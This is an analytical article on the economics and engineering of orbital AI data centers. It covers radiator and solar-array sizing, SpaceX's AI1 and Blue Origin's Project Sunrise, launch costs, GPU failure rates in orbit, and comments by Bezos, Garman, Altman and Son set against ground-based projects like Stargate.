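| 45 °C (318 K) | 522 W/m² | 144 m² |
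| 57 °C (330 K) | 605 W/m² | 124 m² |
| 80 °C (353 K) | 792 W/m² | 95 m² |
| 127 °C (400 K) | 1,306 W/m² | 57 m² |

Critics who assume a cool radiator conclude that it would have to be very large. The Next Web calculated that radiating one megawatt of heat at 20 °C would take about 1,200 square meters, the area of four tennis courts. That figure is roughly correct for 20 °C, but a radiator at 80 °C would need only about half the area.

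Designers cannot keep raising the radiator's temperature, because heat flows only from hotter to colder. The chips must be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant at least slightly hotter than the radiator. Under the published conditions for Nvidia's Rubin processor, coolant enters at 45 °C. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the processor's circuits then run at 85–90 °C, below their limit of 105 °C. They also estimate that coolant above 60 °C would push the circuits past that limit unless the processor slowed down.

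A hotter chip is also less efficient, because more current leaks through its transistors. In the same study, raising the coolant from 45 °C to 60 °C shrinks the radiator by about 17% for a given amount of heat, but the processor runs 14% slower and uses 29% more energy per token. To produce the same number of tokens, the satellite would need more solar panels and a slightly larger radiator. These figures are extrapolations from one published operating point, and nobody has measured them. If they are even roughly right, running today's processors hotter than they run on the ground would gain little.

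Under these limits, AI1's sustained rating looks realistic, since a radiator at 48 °C is close to the conditions Nvidia designs for. Its peak looks harder to maintain, because at 69 °C the radiator would be warmer than the hottest coolant Gaalema and colleagues allow. AI1 would have to keep its peaks short, slow its chips, or move heat out of them better than racks on the ground do. The enlarged design also needs a larger radiator, which would have to be about 147 to 193 square meters to shed an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts at 48 °C.

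### Solar panels and the count for 100 gigawatts

The solar arrays are much larger than the radiator. Cells that convert 25% of the sunlight in orbit produce 340 watts per square meter, so generating 150 kilowatts takes about 440 square meters of panel. SpaceX assumes a lower output of 250 watts per square meter. At that output, the arrays would cover about 600 square meters, more than five times the radiator's area.

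Musk's goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year turns these into very large numbers. The count of satellites depends on which power rating he means:

| Power per satellite | Satellites for 100 GW | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June, average) | 833,000 | 83% |
| 150 kW (June, peak) | 667,000 | 67% |
| 160–210 kW (October, average) | 476,000–625,000 | 48–63% |
| 250 kW (October, peak) | 400,000 | 40% |

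At 150 kilowatts per satellite, SpaceX would use up two thirds of its million satellites, or 667,000, in a single year. They would carry about 73 square kilometers of radiator, more than the area of Manhattan, and 400 square kilometers of solar panel. The average ratings are better for comparing the satellites with data centers on the ground, because they determine how much work the chips do over a year. Measured by average rating, the redesign reduces the number of satellites by a quarter or more.

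It may not reduce the mass, which determines how many flights are needed. SpaceX gives AI1's power per tonne as 70 kilowatts, while Musk's calculation used 100. If the 70 refers to peak power, the June satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes, and 100 gigawatts of peak power weighs 1.43 million tonnes. Launching that on Starship V3 would take about 14,300 flights a year, or 39 a day instead of the 27 implied by Musk's figure. If the 100 gigawatts is average power, it would take 49 flights a day.

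### A panel that generates, computes and cools

In a study published in April 2026, Gaalema and two colleagues at the University of Austin propose a satellite that divides the data center into thousands of thin square panels. Each panel is 1.7 meters on a side and supplies one kilowatt to its own small group of chips. The chips sit between solar cells on the front, which faces the Sun, and a sheet of aluminum on the back. The aluminum radiates heat into space, so the satellite has no separate radiator.

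Heat spreads across the back through a vapor chamber, a flat sealed space containing a little water. The water evaporates where it touches the hot chip module, condenses on cooler parts of the panel, and seeps back through a mesh. This works without a pump over up to about a meter. Each chip module has almost three square meters of its own radiator, so the radiator can stay at 35 °C and the circuits at about 41 °C, compared with more than 80 °C for a processor in a normal rack.

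The radiator is therefore much larger than a conventional one, as large as the solar array. It also serves as the frame for the solar cells, which saves mass. The study puts the complete panel at 3.1 kilograms per square meter, including 2.4 for the radiator. The Space Station's newest solar arrays weigh about 6 kilograms per square meter without chips or cooling.

More than 16,000 of these panels make up one satellite, a strip about 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. It travels to orbit wound around a central hub, and gas-filled tubes unroll it. The satellite weighs about 150 tonnes and supplies about 16 megawatts, or roughly 107 kilowatts per tonne (the study's estimate is 112). Musk's 100 gigawatts would take about 6,250 satellites weighing about 940,000 tonnes in total, just within his limit of a million tonnes.

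Copper wires connect neighboring panels at 100 gigabytes per second, so a large model can run across many panels without the laser links that slow down a scattered constellation. The researchers calculate that 512 panels could run a large language model for 256 users at once, giving each 553 tokens per second.

All of this assumes custom parts that do not exist yet. The chips, wiring and shielding together would weigh less than 700 grams per kilowatt, with only a thin layer of plastic against radiation. The solar cells, which combine silicon with a newer light-absorbing material called perovskite, would have to stay efficient for years at about 66 °C. The satellite is also too heavy for the current Starship. Scaled to V3's 100-tonne payload, the same design would supply about 11 megawatts.

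### Computing inside the memory

*Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026), a June paper from Iowa State University, aims to reduce the heat that the processor produces. Most of the energy in an AI processor goes into moving data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Computing in memory avoids much of this movement. The chip stores the model's numbers as electrical conductances in a grid of memory cells. Voltages representing the input enter along the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up in each column, so the grid does the multiplying and adding where the numbers are stored.

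The researchers simulated these in-memory chips and a processor like Nvidia's A100 with the same limited radiator. The A100 had trouble even when the radiator could handle its total power, because most of the heat came from one small area. It normally draws 400 watts, and with a radiator that could remove 200, it had to run at less than half its usual speed to stay at a safe temperature. Its memory also lost about a quarter of its bandwidth at 85 °C. The in-memory chips heated up much more evenly and performed 10 to 40 times as many operations as the A100 when cooling was tightly limited.

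That range overstates what AI1 could gain. Mugdho and colleagues assume that a radiator sheds only 100 watts per square meter, one fourteenth of AI1's design figure. With a better radiator, the ordinary processor could run at full speed and the gap would narrow. The A100 also dates from 2020, and newer processors do more work per watt. The in-memory design exists only in simulation, and converting its column currents back into digital numbers uses much of its power. But any real gain in operations per watt would be worth more in orbit than on the ground, because it would shrink the solar arrays as well as the radiator.

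### What heat costs in mass

Heat does not rule out orbital data centers. A radiator of 110 to 130 square meters can cool a rack of today's chips at temperatures they tolerate, and it is much smaller than the solar arrays the satellite needs. But the radiator adds weight to the satellite, which raises the cost of launching it.

The weight depends on the kind of radiator. Space Station-era radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought, so one for 150 kilowatts would weigh 11.5 tonnes, more than five times as much as the whole of AI1. Forethought thinks panels of lightweight carbon fiber with selective coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the radiator's weight to 420–880 kilograms, or 20–40% of the satellite's weight. So far, engineers have made only prototype panels from suitable materials. A small meteoroid could also puncture AI1's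 pumped radiator, and no one could come to fix the leak. SpaceX has added shielding and spare pumping loops, which increase the weight.

The solar arrays may be the harder part to lighten. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that those on SpaceX's newest internet satellites produce about 50 watts per kilogram. At that rate, arrays for 150 kilowatts would alone weigh 3 tonnes, more than AI1's implied total weight. Musk says that much of AI1's technology comes from those satellites, but if the estimate is right, AI1 would need much lighter arrays to reach even 70 kilowatts per tonne.

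SpaceX plans to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. It can learn from them fairly quickly whether the radiator unfolds and keeps a full rack cool, but leaks and worn pumps may take years to appear. The company wants its new factory in Bastrop, Texas, to start producing thousands of satellites as soon as late 2027, so it would have to commit to a radiator design after less than a year of testing in orbit.

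## Bezos: Blue Origin's plan and Amazon's doubts

Jeff Bezos agrees with Musk that computing will move into orbit, but he expects it to take much longer. At Italian Tech Week in Turin in October 2025, he predicted gigawatt-scale data centers in space within 10 to 20 years. He said they would cost less than data centers on the ground "in the next couple of decades", according to Gizmodo's *Jeff Bezos's New AI Hardware Startup Isn't Even His Biggest Moonshot*. He compared the idea to weather and communications satellites, which had already improved life on Earth. "The next step is going to be data centers and other kinds of manufacturing," Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying.

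Dave Limp, who runs Blue Origin, gave a vaguer timeline, expecting data centers in space "in our life". Phil Metzger, a research professor at the University of Central Florida, first expected data centers in orbit to take 30 to 50 years to become cheaper than those on Earth. He then calculated the time twice and got 10 to 11 years both times, close to the early end of Bezos's range.

On CNBC on May 20, 2026, shortly before SpaceX sold its shares, Bezos called the idea of data centers in space "very realistic" but thought two to three years was too ambitious (Jain, 2026, *Jeff Bezos Backs Elon Musk's 'Very Realistic' Plan For Space-Based Data Centers*). He described Musk's dates as a way of motivating people: "if you want it in six years, say three". Doubling Musk's forecast of two to three years would give 2030 to 2032, still earlier than the 2035 to 2045 that Bezos had predicted in Turin.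 Bezos added that he didn't think anyone knew how long it would take.

### Bezos's two conditions

In the same interview, Bezos said two things would have to change. Launch costs must fall by a factor of ten, which he said Blue Origin was working on. Energy must also become a larger share of the cost of a data center on the ground, because free energy is the biggest advantage of being in space. Energy is now less than 15% of the total cost of ownership, but he expects that share to rise because energy will get more expensive and chips cheaper.

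These two changes would have different effects. Suppose that a data center on the ground costs $100 over its life, of which $15 is for energy:

| Case | Energy | Everything else | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, at Bezos's upper limit | $15 | $85 | 15% |
| Everything else costs half as much | $15 | $42.50 | 26% |
| Everything else costs half as much and energy costs twice as much | $30 | $42.50 | 41% |

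Cheaper chips raise energy's share of total costs without raising the energy bill. A company that moved to orbit would still save only $15 on energy, plus whatever it no longer spent on land, buildings and cooling plants. The satellite and its launch would have to cost less than those savings. Only more expensive energy would increase what a company could afford to spend on launches. Cheaper chips would, however, reduce the loss when one fails in orbit.

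Bezos's conditions are about cost, whereas Musk's argument is mainly about the scarcity of power. A company that cannot get a grid connection for five years may accept more expensive power in orbit, even if energy is a small part of its budget. That would bring the date forward, but only for customers who would rather pay more than wait.

### Project Sunrise

On March 19, 2026, Blue Origin applied to the FCC to launch up to 51,600 satellites that would operate as a data center, a plan it calls Project Sunrise. Amazon's satellite unit had already urged the FCC to reject SpaceX's similar proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026).

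Blue Origin made a more modest case than SpaceX, which had told the FCC that orbital data centers were "the most efficient way" to meet the demand. Blue Origin called its satellites "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure" and a "new compute tier" free of constraints on the ground, according to *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026). But the companies' reasons overlap. ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* quotes Blue Origin on "always-on solar energy" and the absence of land costs.

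The satellites would fly in circular, Sun-synchronous orbits 500 to 1,800 km high, with about 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane, so the full constellation would fill between 52 and 172 planes. The orbits would be tilted 97 to 104 degrees from the equator, according to Tom's Hardware. Higher orbits need more tilt to stay Sun-synchronous, because the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge weakens with height. At 1,800 km, a signal would take at least 12 milliseconds to go up and back, a short delay for most AI requests.

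The satellites would send data mainly over laser links and use radio only for tracking and commands, according to Behind the Black's *Blue Origin files FCC application*. To reach customers, Project Sunrise depends on TeraWave, a separate network of more than 5,000 communications satellites that Blue Origin also plans. AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise* reported that the company had not launched any of them and intended to launch the first before the end of 2027. SpaceX can reach customers through Starlink, but Blue Origin must build its own network before its computing satellites are of much use.

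Blue Origin has published no timetable for Project Sunrise, and it has asked the FCC not to impose one. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a public notice of April 17, lists the rules the company wants waived. One normally requires a licensee to have half of its constellation's satellites working within six years and the rest within nine. Another requires a bond, which the licensee can lose by missing those deadlines. Amazon has had trouble meeting the six-year deadline for its internet constellation, Leo, and has asked for more time to launch about 1,600 satellites. With both waivers, Blue Origin could hold a license for years at little cost while it waited for launch prices to fall.

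In its April notice, the FCC found only that the application was acceptable for review, and it kept the right to send the application back. The American Astronomical Society (2026), which represents more than 8,500 astronomers, asked the agency in May to deny the application. The FCC has not announced a decision on Project Sunrise since then.

Blue Origin would need fewer satellites than SpaceX to meet its founder's forecast. If each of its 51,600 satellites supplied 120 kilowatts, as SpaceX's AI1 was first meant to, the constellation would provide 6.2 gigawatts. Each would need to supply only about 19 kilowatts for the total to reach one gigawatt. *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026) quotes an unnamed critic who said the project needs "a network that doesn't exist, a rocket that's hardly flown, and FCC approval".

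### New Glenn's three flights

The rocket is New Glenn, which has a reusable booster and a new upper stage for each flight. Around the time of its debut in January 2025, Limp expected six to eight launches that year, but Blue Origin managed two, according to Fortune (2026). The first reached orbit but lost its booster. The second, in November, sent two NASA probes toward Mars, and Blue Origin recovered the booster, which only SpaceX had done before on an orbital launch. The third flight, in April 2026, left a communications satellite in the wrong orbit.

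On May 28, a New Glenn rocket exploded during an engine test on the ground. Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) reported that the explosion destroyed the rocket and damaged Blue Origin's only working launch pad. After a similar Falcon 9 accident in 2016, SpaceX needed more than a year to repair its pad. It still resumed flights within four and a half months because it had a second pad in Florida, according to KSL's *Blue Origin faces months of delays after rocket explosion damages launch pad*. Without a second working pad, Blue Origin had to rebuild before it could launch New Glenn again.

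The company first planned to resume flights by the end of 2026, and Bezos said in October that he still expected one in December. In a memo to staff on November 4, Limp moved the date to January 2027, blaming delays in rebuilding the pad, caused partly by bad summer weather. A person told CNBC that the change was about ten days, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report on the CNBC story, *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026). By January, New Glenn will have been out of service for at least seven months.

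Blue Origin's plans for the rocket are far larger than its record. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026) describes the expansion that the company announced in October:

- It aims to fly several times a week by the end of the decade.
- It has asked the Federal Aviation Administration to raise the limit at its existing pad from 12 launches a year to 50.
- It is building a second pad next to the first for a larger New Glenn, with nine booster engines instead of seven, and plans more pads elsewhere on the Florida coast.
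- It is spending $330 million on a factory, due in the summer of 2027, that could make up to 150 upper stages a year.

The factory's output of about three stages a week matches Blue Origin's intended flight rate. It also suggests that the company expects to keep discarding upper stages, which will make Bezos's tenfold cut in launch costs harder to achieve. SpaceX, by contrast, intends to reuse all of Starship.

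These flight rates would be enough for Bezos's forecast but not for anything like Musk's. The current New Glenn can lift about 45 tonnes to low orbit. If Blue Origin's satellites resembled AI1, at roughly 2.1 tonnes each, one rocket could carry 21 of them, with a combined average power of 2.5 megawatts. Launching one gigawatt would then take about 400 flights, or eight years at 50 flights a year and less than three at 150. The full constellation would take nearly 2,500 flights. Rockets can carry less to near-polar orbits, so the actual number of flights would be higher, although the larger New Glenn would reduce it.

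Computing satellites would also have to wait for flights on New Glenn, which has to launch the TeraWave network, lunar missions for NASA and satellites for Amazon Leo. Amazon Leo had booked 24 flights by early 2026, and the rocket was due to carry 48 of its satellites a few days after the May explosion.

### Garman's objections

Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which has more than 900 data centers. Bezos no longer manages Amazon and owns Blue Origin separately, so the two companies can take different views of data centers in space. Garman first gave his view on February 3, 2026, the day after Musk announced that SpaceX had bought xAI. *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports his remarks at a San Francisco conference held by Cisco, the network equipment maker.

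Garman's main objection was that server racks are heavy and launching them is "just not economical" (Çıtak, 2026, *Garman vs. Musk*). He also said that there were not enough rockets to launch a million satellites, that signals would be delayed, and that humanity had "yet to build a permanent structure in space". But he did not reject the idea outright. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* quotes him as saying that "it all depends on your timeline" and that there were "a lot of compelling ideas" about data centers in space.

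Some of these objections are stronger than others. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, and a constellation doesn't require a permanent structure because its operator replaces satellites as they wear out. Delay is a minor problem for a chatbot, but it matters more for cloud software that constantly exchanges data with machines on the ground. Weight is a real difficulty. A rack like the one AI1 is meant to match weighs well over a tonne, so SpaceX would have to remove much of that weight to fit the chips, solar arrays and radiator into about two tonnes.

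Garman was more definite in November, when he said on the Source Podcast that orbital data centers were "highly unlikely" to be economically feasible or practical in the next decade or two. Giella reports that Garman named "relatively infrequent and expensive" rocket launches as the main barrier.

Amazon's own experience that month supported him. On November 15, a United Launch Alliance Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes into its flight and lost 40 Leo satellites, according to *ULA Vulcan Rocket Launch Fails, Losing 40 Amazon Leo Satellites* (Gil, 2026). Amazon had turned to Vulcan and other rockets while New Glenn was out of service. By early 2026, it had contracted for 102 launches, according to Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX*, and 62 of them were on Vulcan or New Glenn. Amazon has struggled to launch internet satellites on schedule, so it has good reason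 to doubt that it could soon launch data centers.

This is better evidence about the next few years than about 2040. SpaceX increased its launches from 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, and Starship could make flights more frequent and cheaper. Garman would be right about two decades only if Starship and New Glenn fell well short of their makers' goals for most of that time, or if other costs kept orbit expensive. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, told Giella that she expects truly large data centers in orbit in the mid-2030s. Her estimate covers when they could be launched but not whether they would be cheaper than data centers on the ground.

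Cheaper launches might also help SpaceX long before they help Amazon, because SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost while Amazon has to pay the launch company's price. If SpaceX has the only cheap rocket, it has little reason to pass the savings on to Amazon, which competes with it in both satellite internet and computing. Garman could therefore be right about AWS even if Musk is right about SpaceX.

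Bezos does not seem to have answered Garman directly, but in the May interview he had already accepted that launches cost ten times too much. The two men disagree mainly about how fast that will change. Bezos's forecast runs to 2045, and Garman's "decade or two" ends between 2036 and 2046, so they are making opposite predictions about almost the same years. Garman also acknowledged in February that Blue Origin "may actually come in handy", but said "they have to get their cost way down", according to Business Chief's *Why AWS' CEO Says Space Data Centres Are Not a Near Prospect*.

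### An option in orbit and $220 billion on the ground

For Blue Origin, Project Sunrise works like a financial option, in which a buyer pays a small amount now for the right to make a larger purchase later. An application to the FCC costs far less than a constellation. If launches become cheap, Blue Origin could have a rocket, a license and a communications network ready. If they don't, it can still use New Glenn and its new pads for internet satellites and NASA's missions. The option would be worth less if the FCC refused the waivers, because Blue Origin would have to launch more than 25,000 satellites within six years of receiving a license.

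Amazon, meanwhile, is investing far more money on the ground. It expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October podcast with Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive. Blue Origin has put more than $3 billion into its Florida facilities over the years, which equals about five days of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026.

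Jassy said AWS had sold all of its computing capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and much for 2028. These figures support Musk's claim that computing power is scarce, but Amazon is responding by building more capacity on the ground. Jassy also thinks inference is still about ten times too expensive for most companies to add it to their existing software. Satellites that cost more to run than data centers on the ground would not help AWS win those customers, even if they were available now.

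Amazon's way of buying equipment makes waiting less risky. It invests in buildings about two years before it needs them and can use them for 30 years, but it orders servers only a few months ahead, as Jassy explained in 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). Most of its server agreements last five years, and it usually breaks even after three. If data centers in orbit became cheaper around 2040, Amazon could stop filling its buildings with new servers and rent capacity in space instead. It would lose some of the buildings' value, but the chips, which cost much more, would be due for replacement anyway.

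Amazon has also met local opposition to new data centers on the ground. In October, Garman then announced that the company would spend $1 billion on communities that host its data centers, according to Scripps News' *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). That is less than half a percent of Amazon's capital spending for one year. For Amazon to prefer orbit, opposition would have to stop or delay its projects, not just make them slightly more expensive.

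## Altman: build on the ground first

Sam Altman's objection to orbital data centers is mainly about timing. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, he was replying to Anant Goenka, managing director of the Indian Express newspaper, when he called the idea "ridiculous" in New Delhi. He was referring only to "the current landscape". He expected the idea to make sense someday, but not to "matter at scale this decade", according to Fox Business.

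Altman gave two reasons, which TechRadar's *Sam Altman says plans for data centers in space are 'ridiculous'* quotes most fully. He cited the "very rough math of launch costs relative to the cost of power" on Earth. He also said that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, "still break a lot", and asked how anyone would fix one in orbit.

Altman's forecast covers about four years, so it conflicts with Musk's claim that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI by 2028 or 2029, but not with Bezos's estimate of 10 to 20 years. However, Altman never said what "at scale" means. If SpaceX launched a thousand of its first computing satellites by the end of 2029, they would supply 120 megawatts. SpaceX could call that a success, and Altman could reply that one OpenAI site in Texas was already using almost seven times as much power in 2026.

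### Altman's own interest in space

Altman had brought up the idea himself on a podcast in July 2025, seven months before New Delhi. He guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time" and wondered about putting them in space, according to Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing*. He has also suggested building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

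That summer he began talks with Stoke Space, a start-up near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket. The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks in December 2025. Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk* repeats the Journal's description of one proposal, a multibillion-dollar series of investments that could eventually have given OpenAI control of Stoke. According to GeekWire, the talks picked up in the fall but were no longer active when the Journal published its report.

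In January 2026, unnamed sources told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Altman agreed with Musk on the physics and was prepared to spend billions on a place in space. The sources thought the two were unlikely to work together during their court fight. A month later, in New Delhi, Altman called the idea of data centers in space ridiculous.

The statements can be reconciled, although Gizmodo described them as a change of heart. Someone can accept the physics and expect orbital computing to become profitable eventually, yet doubt that it will matter before 2030. *AI is running out of power* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a similar view from Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of SpaceX's Raptor engine. Thornburg thinks engineers will make orbital data centers work, and that it is "just a matter of how long". The Stoke talks are also consistent with this view, because rockets take years to develop.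 Blue Origin announced New Glenn in 2016 and first launched it in 2025, so a company that wants its own rocket in the 2030s has to start early.

Altman's tone is harder to explain, because people who plan to spend billions on something do not usually call it ridiculous a few weeks later, even with qualifiers. But by February his talks with Stoke had ended, and Musk had merged the world's busiest launch company with one of OpenAI's competitors. Altman may have kept the same forecast but had more reason to stress the doubtful part. The accounts of his private views come from unnamed sources, so his public remarks are firmer evidence.

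In July 2026, the month after SpaceX's share sale, Altman went further and accused Musk of "selling public market investors on short-term data centres in space", as The Nightly reported. SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion, more than the $75 billion it had planned, but its shares had just closed at a record low of $145.30, below the $150 at which they began trading.

"Short-term" matches what Altman said in New Delhi, but he was now questioning Musk's honesty as well as his timeline. The accusation fits Musk's public statements better than SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company gave no date for the 100-gigawatt goal and warned that orbital computing might never be profitable. Brookings, a Washington research institution, noted that SpaceX had relied on the idea in its share sale although questions remained about cooling large data centers in space.

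Neither man is a neutral judge. Musk sells the rockets, controls the company that would own the satellites, and has a pay package that depends partly on building them. Altman runs OpenAI, which depends on data centers on the ground and competes with SpaceX for customers and capital. Forethought thinks cheap orbital computing probably depends on SpaceX. If so, success in orbit would leave OpenAI buying launches or computing power from a competitor, which gives Altman a reason both to play down the idea in public and to want a rocket of his own.

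### What happens when a chip breaks in orbit

Altman is right that GPUs often break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training an AI model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused roughly half of them. At that rate, about 8% of the GPUs would develop a fault each year.

Only three of the interruptions required significant work from Meta's engineers, and software handled the rest. An operator in orbit could use the same kind of software, which detects a fault and restarts the work on healthy chips. But on the ground, a technician can then replace the broken part.

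Faults also do more damage in training than in inference, because a single fault in training can stop thousands of GPUs. A satellite that runs inference on its own can switch off a broken chip and continue with less capacity, if the remaining chips can hold the model.

How much capacity a satellite loses depends on how many faults are permanent. Restarting a GPU clears some faults, so 8% a year is probably too high an estimate of permanent failures in a data center on the ground. Testing before launch could also remove chips that would fail early. Vibration during launch and radiation in orbit would raise the rate, and no operator has flown enough AI chips to measure the actual rate in orbit. The table shows three possible rates for a satellite with 72 GPUs, the number in the Nvidia rack that Musk compared with AI1.

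| Permanent failures a year | GPUs working after five years | Average capacity over five years | Spares needed to keep 72 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 95% | 7 |
| 4% | 59 | 90% | 14 |
| 8% | 47 | 82% | 29 |

At the middle rate, a satellite without spares would lose about 10% of its computing over five years. Preventing that loss would take 14 spare GPUs, or 20% more chips. Spares that stay off until something fails need no extra solar panels or radiator, but they would pay for themselves only if the rest of the satellite and its launch cost about as much as the chips. If launches become as cheap as Musk expects, it may make more sense to let each satellite lose capacity and launch new ones.

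TechRadar goes further than Altman did, claiming that modern AI chips cannot survive radiation in space. Google's proton-beam tests and Starcloud's Nvidia chip in orbit are evidence against this, at least in low orbits. Radiation causes errors and wear, but it does not rule out using ordinary chips.

Failures in parts that all the chips share are a bigger danger, because a coolant leak, a failed power converter or a jammed solar array could disable all 72 GPUs at once. A technician on the ground could replace a failed pump in an afternoon, but the same failure in orbit would strand the satellite and about $3 million worth of chips, at Forethought's price for computing hardware. Axios expects operators to need major advances in robotics unless they are willing to launch a new satellite after every hardware failure, which overstates the problem when a single chip fails but not when a pump does.

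SpaceX already replaces whole satellites in its Starlink network, and it can do the same with Starmind. A gigawatt of computing would take more than 8,000 AI1 satellites, so losing a few would barely affect the total. The repair problem therefore makes orbital computing more expensive but not impossible. Altman's other reason, the cost of launches, matters more because it also determines the cost of each replacement.

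### How quickly the chips age

Chips become outdated even if they never break. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, measures it in H100-equivalents, each matching one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at one million H100-equivalents for 1.2 gigawatts. Based on past gains in efficiency, it projects 4.2 million for 2 gigawatts at a site in neighboring Shackelford County, due in late 2028. That site would do about two and a half times as much computing per watt as the one in Abilene.

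The owner of a data center on the ground can replace old chips with new ones in the same building, on the same power connection. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said OpenAI will be able to upgrade its future sites "repeatedly with each new generation". A satellite's solar panels and radiator serve only the chips they were launched with. If efficiency kept improving at the same pace, a five-year-old satellite would do about a tenth as much computing as a new one with the same power.

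But aging also makes repair less important. A GPU that fails in its fifth year has little value left, and few owners would pay much to fix it even on the ground. An owner with a limited grid connection may scrap old chips early to free up power for better ones. In orbit, nobody else can use the sunlight that falls on an old satellite, so its operator might as well run it until it fails or has to leave orbit. However, the panels, radiator and launch must pay for themselves within the life of one set of chips, while Amazon expects to use its buildings on the ground for 30 years.

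### What OpenAI is building

OpenAI's alternative is Stargate, a $500 billion data center program that it announced in January 2025 and is building with the software company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others. Its first goal was to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. On April 29, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed this goal and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

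"Securing" capacity means having contracts for it, and most of it did not exist yet. Less than two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found only 0.6 gigawatts in operation, all of it in Abilene. Its researchers used satellite images, permits and company statements to track seven sites:

| Site | Planned capacity | Power source | Completion expected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Third quarter of 2026 |
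| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Unknown |

At least three of these sites will burn natural gas in their own power plants. This lets OpenAI's partners avoid the long wait for a grid connection, but Epoch AI expects it to raise the cost. OpenAI can already use this approach on the ground to address the shortage that Musk describes.

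OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have brought the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Abilene was due to reach 1,154 megawatts by November 1 but had 824, according to Epoch AI's November 18 figures, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* lists. OpenAI still trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

OpenAI added much larger projects over the summer. In July it announced a $30 billion, 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, according to Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*. That sum cannot include all the chips, which would cost about $82 billion at Forethought's price.

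In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that the site would have at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. SB Energy will build and own the campus. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. To match those 800 megawatts, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 6,700 satellites of 120 kilowatts each, and it expects to begin deploying them in 2028 at the earliest.

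The Ohio project also shows roughly what new power costs on the ground. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. If these supply the whole 10 gigawatts, they will cost about $3.7 billion per gigawatt before fuel, or roughly one seventh of what Forethought estimates for the computing hardware. Moving to orbit would save the cost of the plant and lines, but that money would have to help pay for solar arrays, radiators and rockets.

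Money may limit OpenAI's plans as much as electricity does. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, which suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay was not enough for the project's backers. OpenAI's 20-year lease runs until at least 2046, a year after the latest date in Bezos's forecast for gigawatt-scale data centers in orbit. The company would still owe rent in Ohio if computing in orbit became cheaper in the 2030s.

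The big sites will not help much before 2028. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects were lagging. This gives Musk's view some support, because if AI companies will take capacity in such small pieces, a constellation could attract customers before it reached a gigawatt. On Musk's assumptions, two or three Starship flights would carry as much capacity as one of these sites. But OpenAI needed the smaller sites in 2026, before SpaceX had launched a prototype.

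### SoftBank's bet on the next few years

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, defended building on the ground in June 2026 when an investor asked whether he planned to put data centers in space, according to Gizmodo's *Softbank CEO Shoots Down Musk’s Plan for Orbital Data Centers*. Son replied that "he who strikes first wins" and that "the next few years will be far more important" in the battle for AI than anything a decade or so away.

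Son also argued that the main benefit of orbit would be cheaper electricity, which is only a small part of what an AI data center costs to run. Chips, servers and other equipment account for most of the rest. A company that put a data center in orbit would still have to buy that equipment, and would also have to pay for launches and deal with communication delays.

His point about cost is consistent with Bezos's estimate that energy is less than 15% of the total. It is a good answer to the claim that free sunlight will make computing cheaper, but a weaker one to Musk's argument about scarcity.

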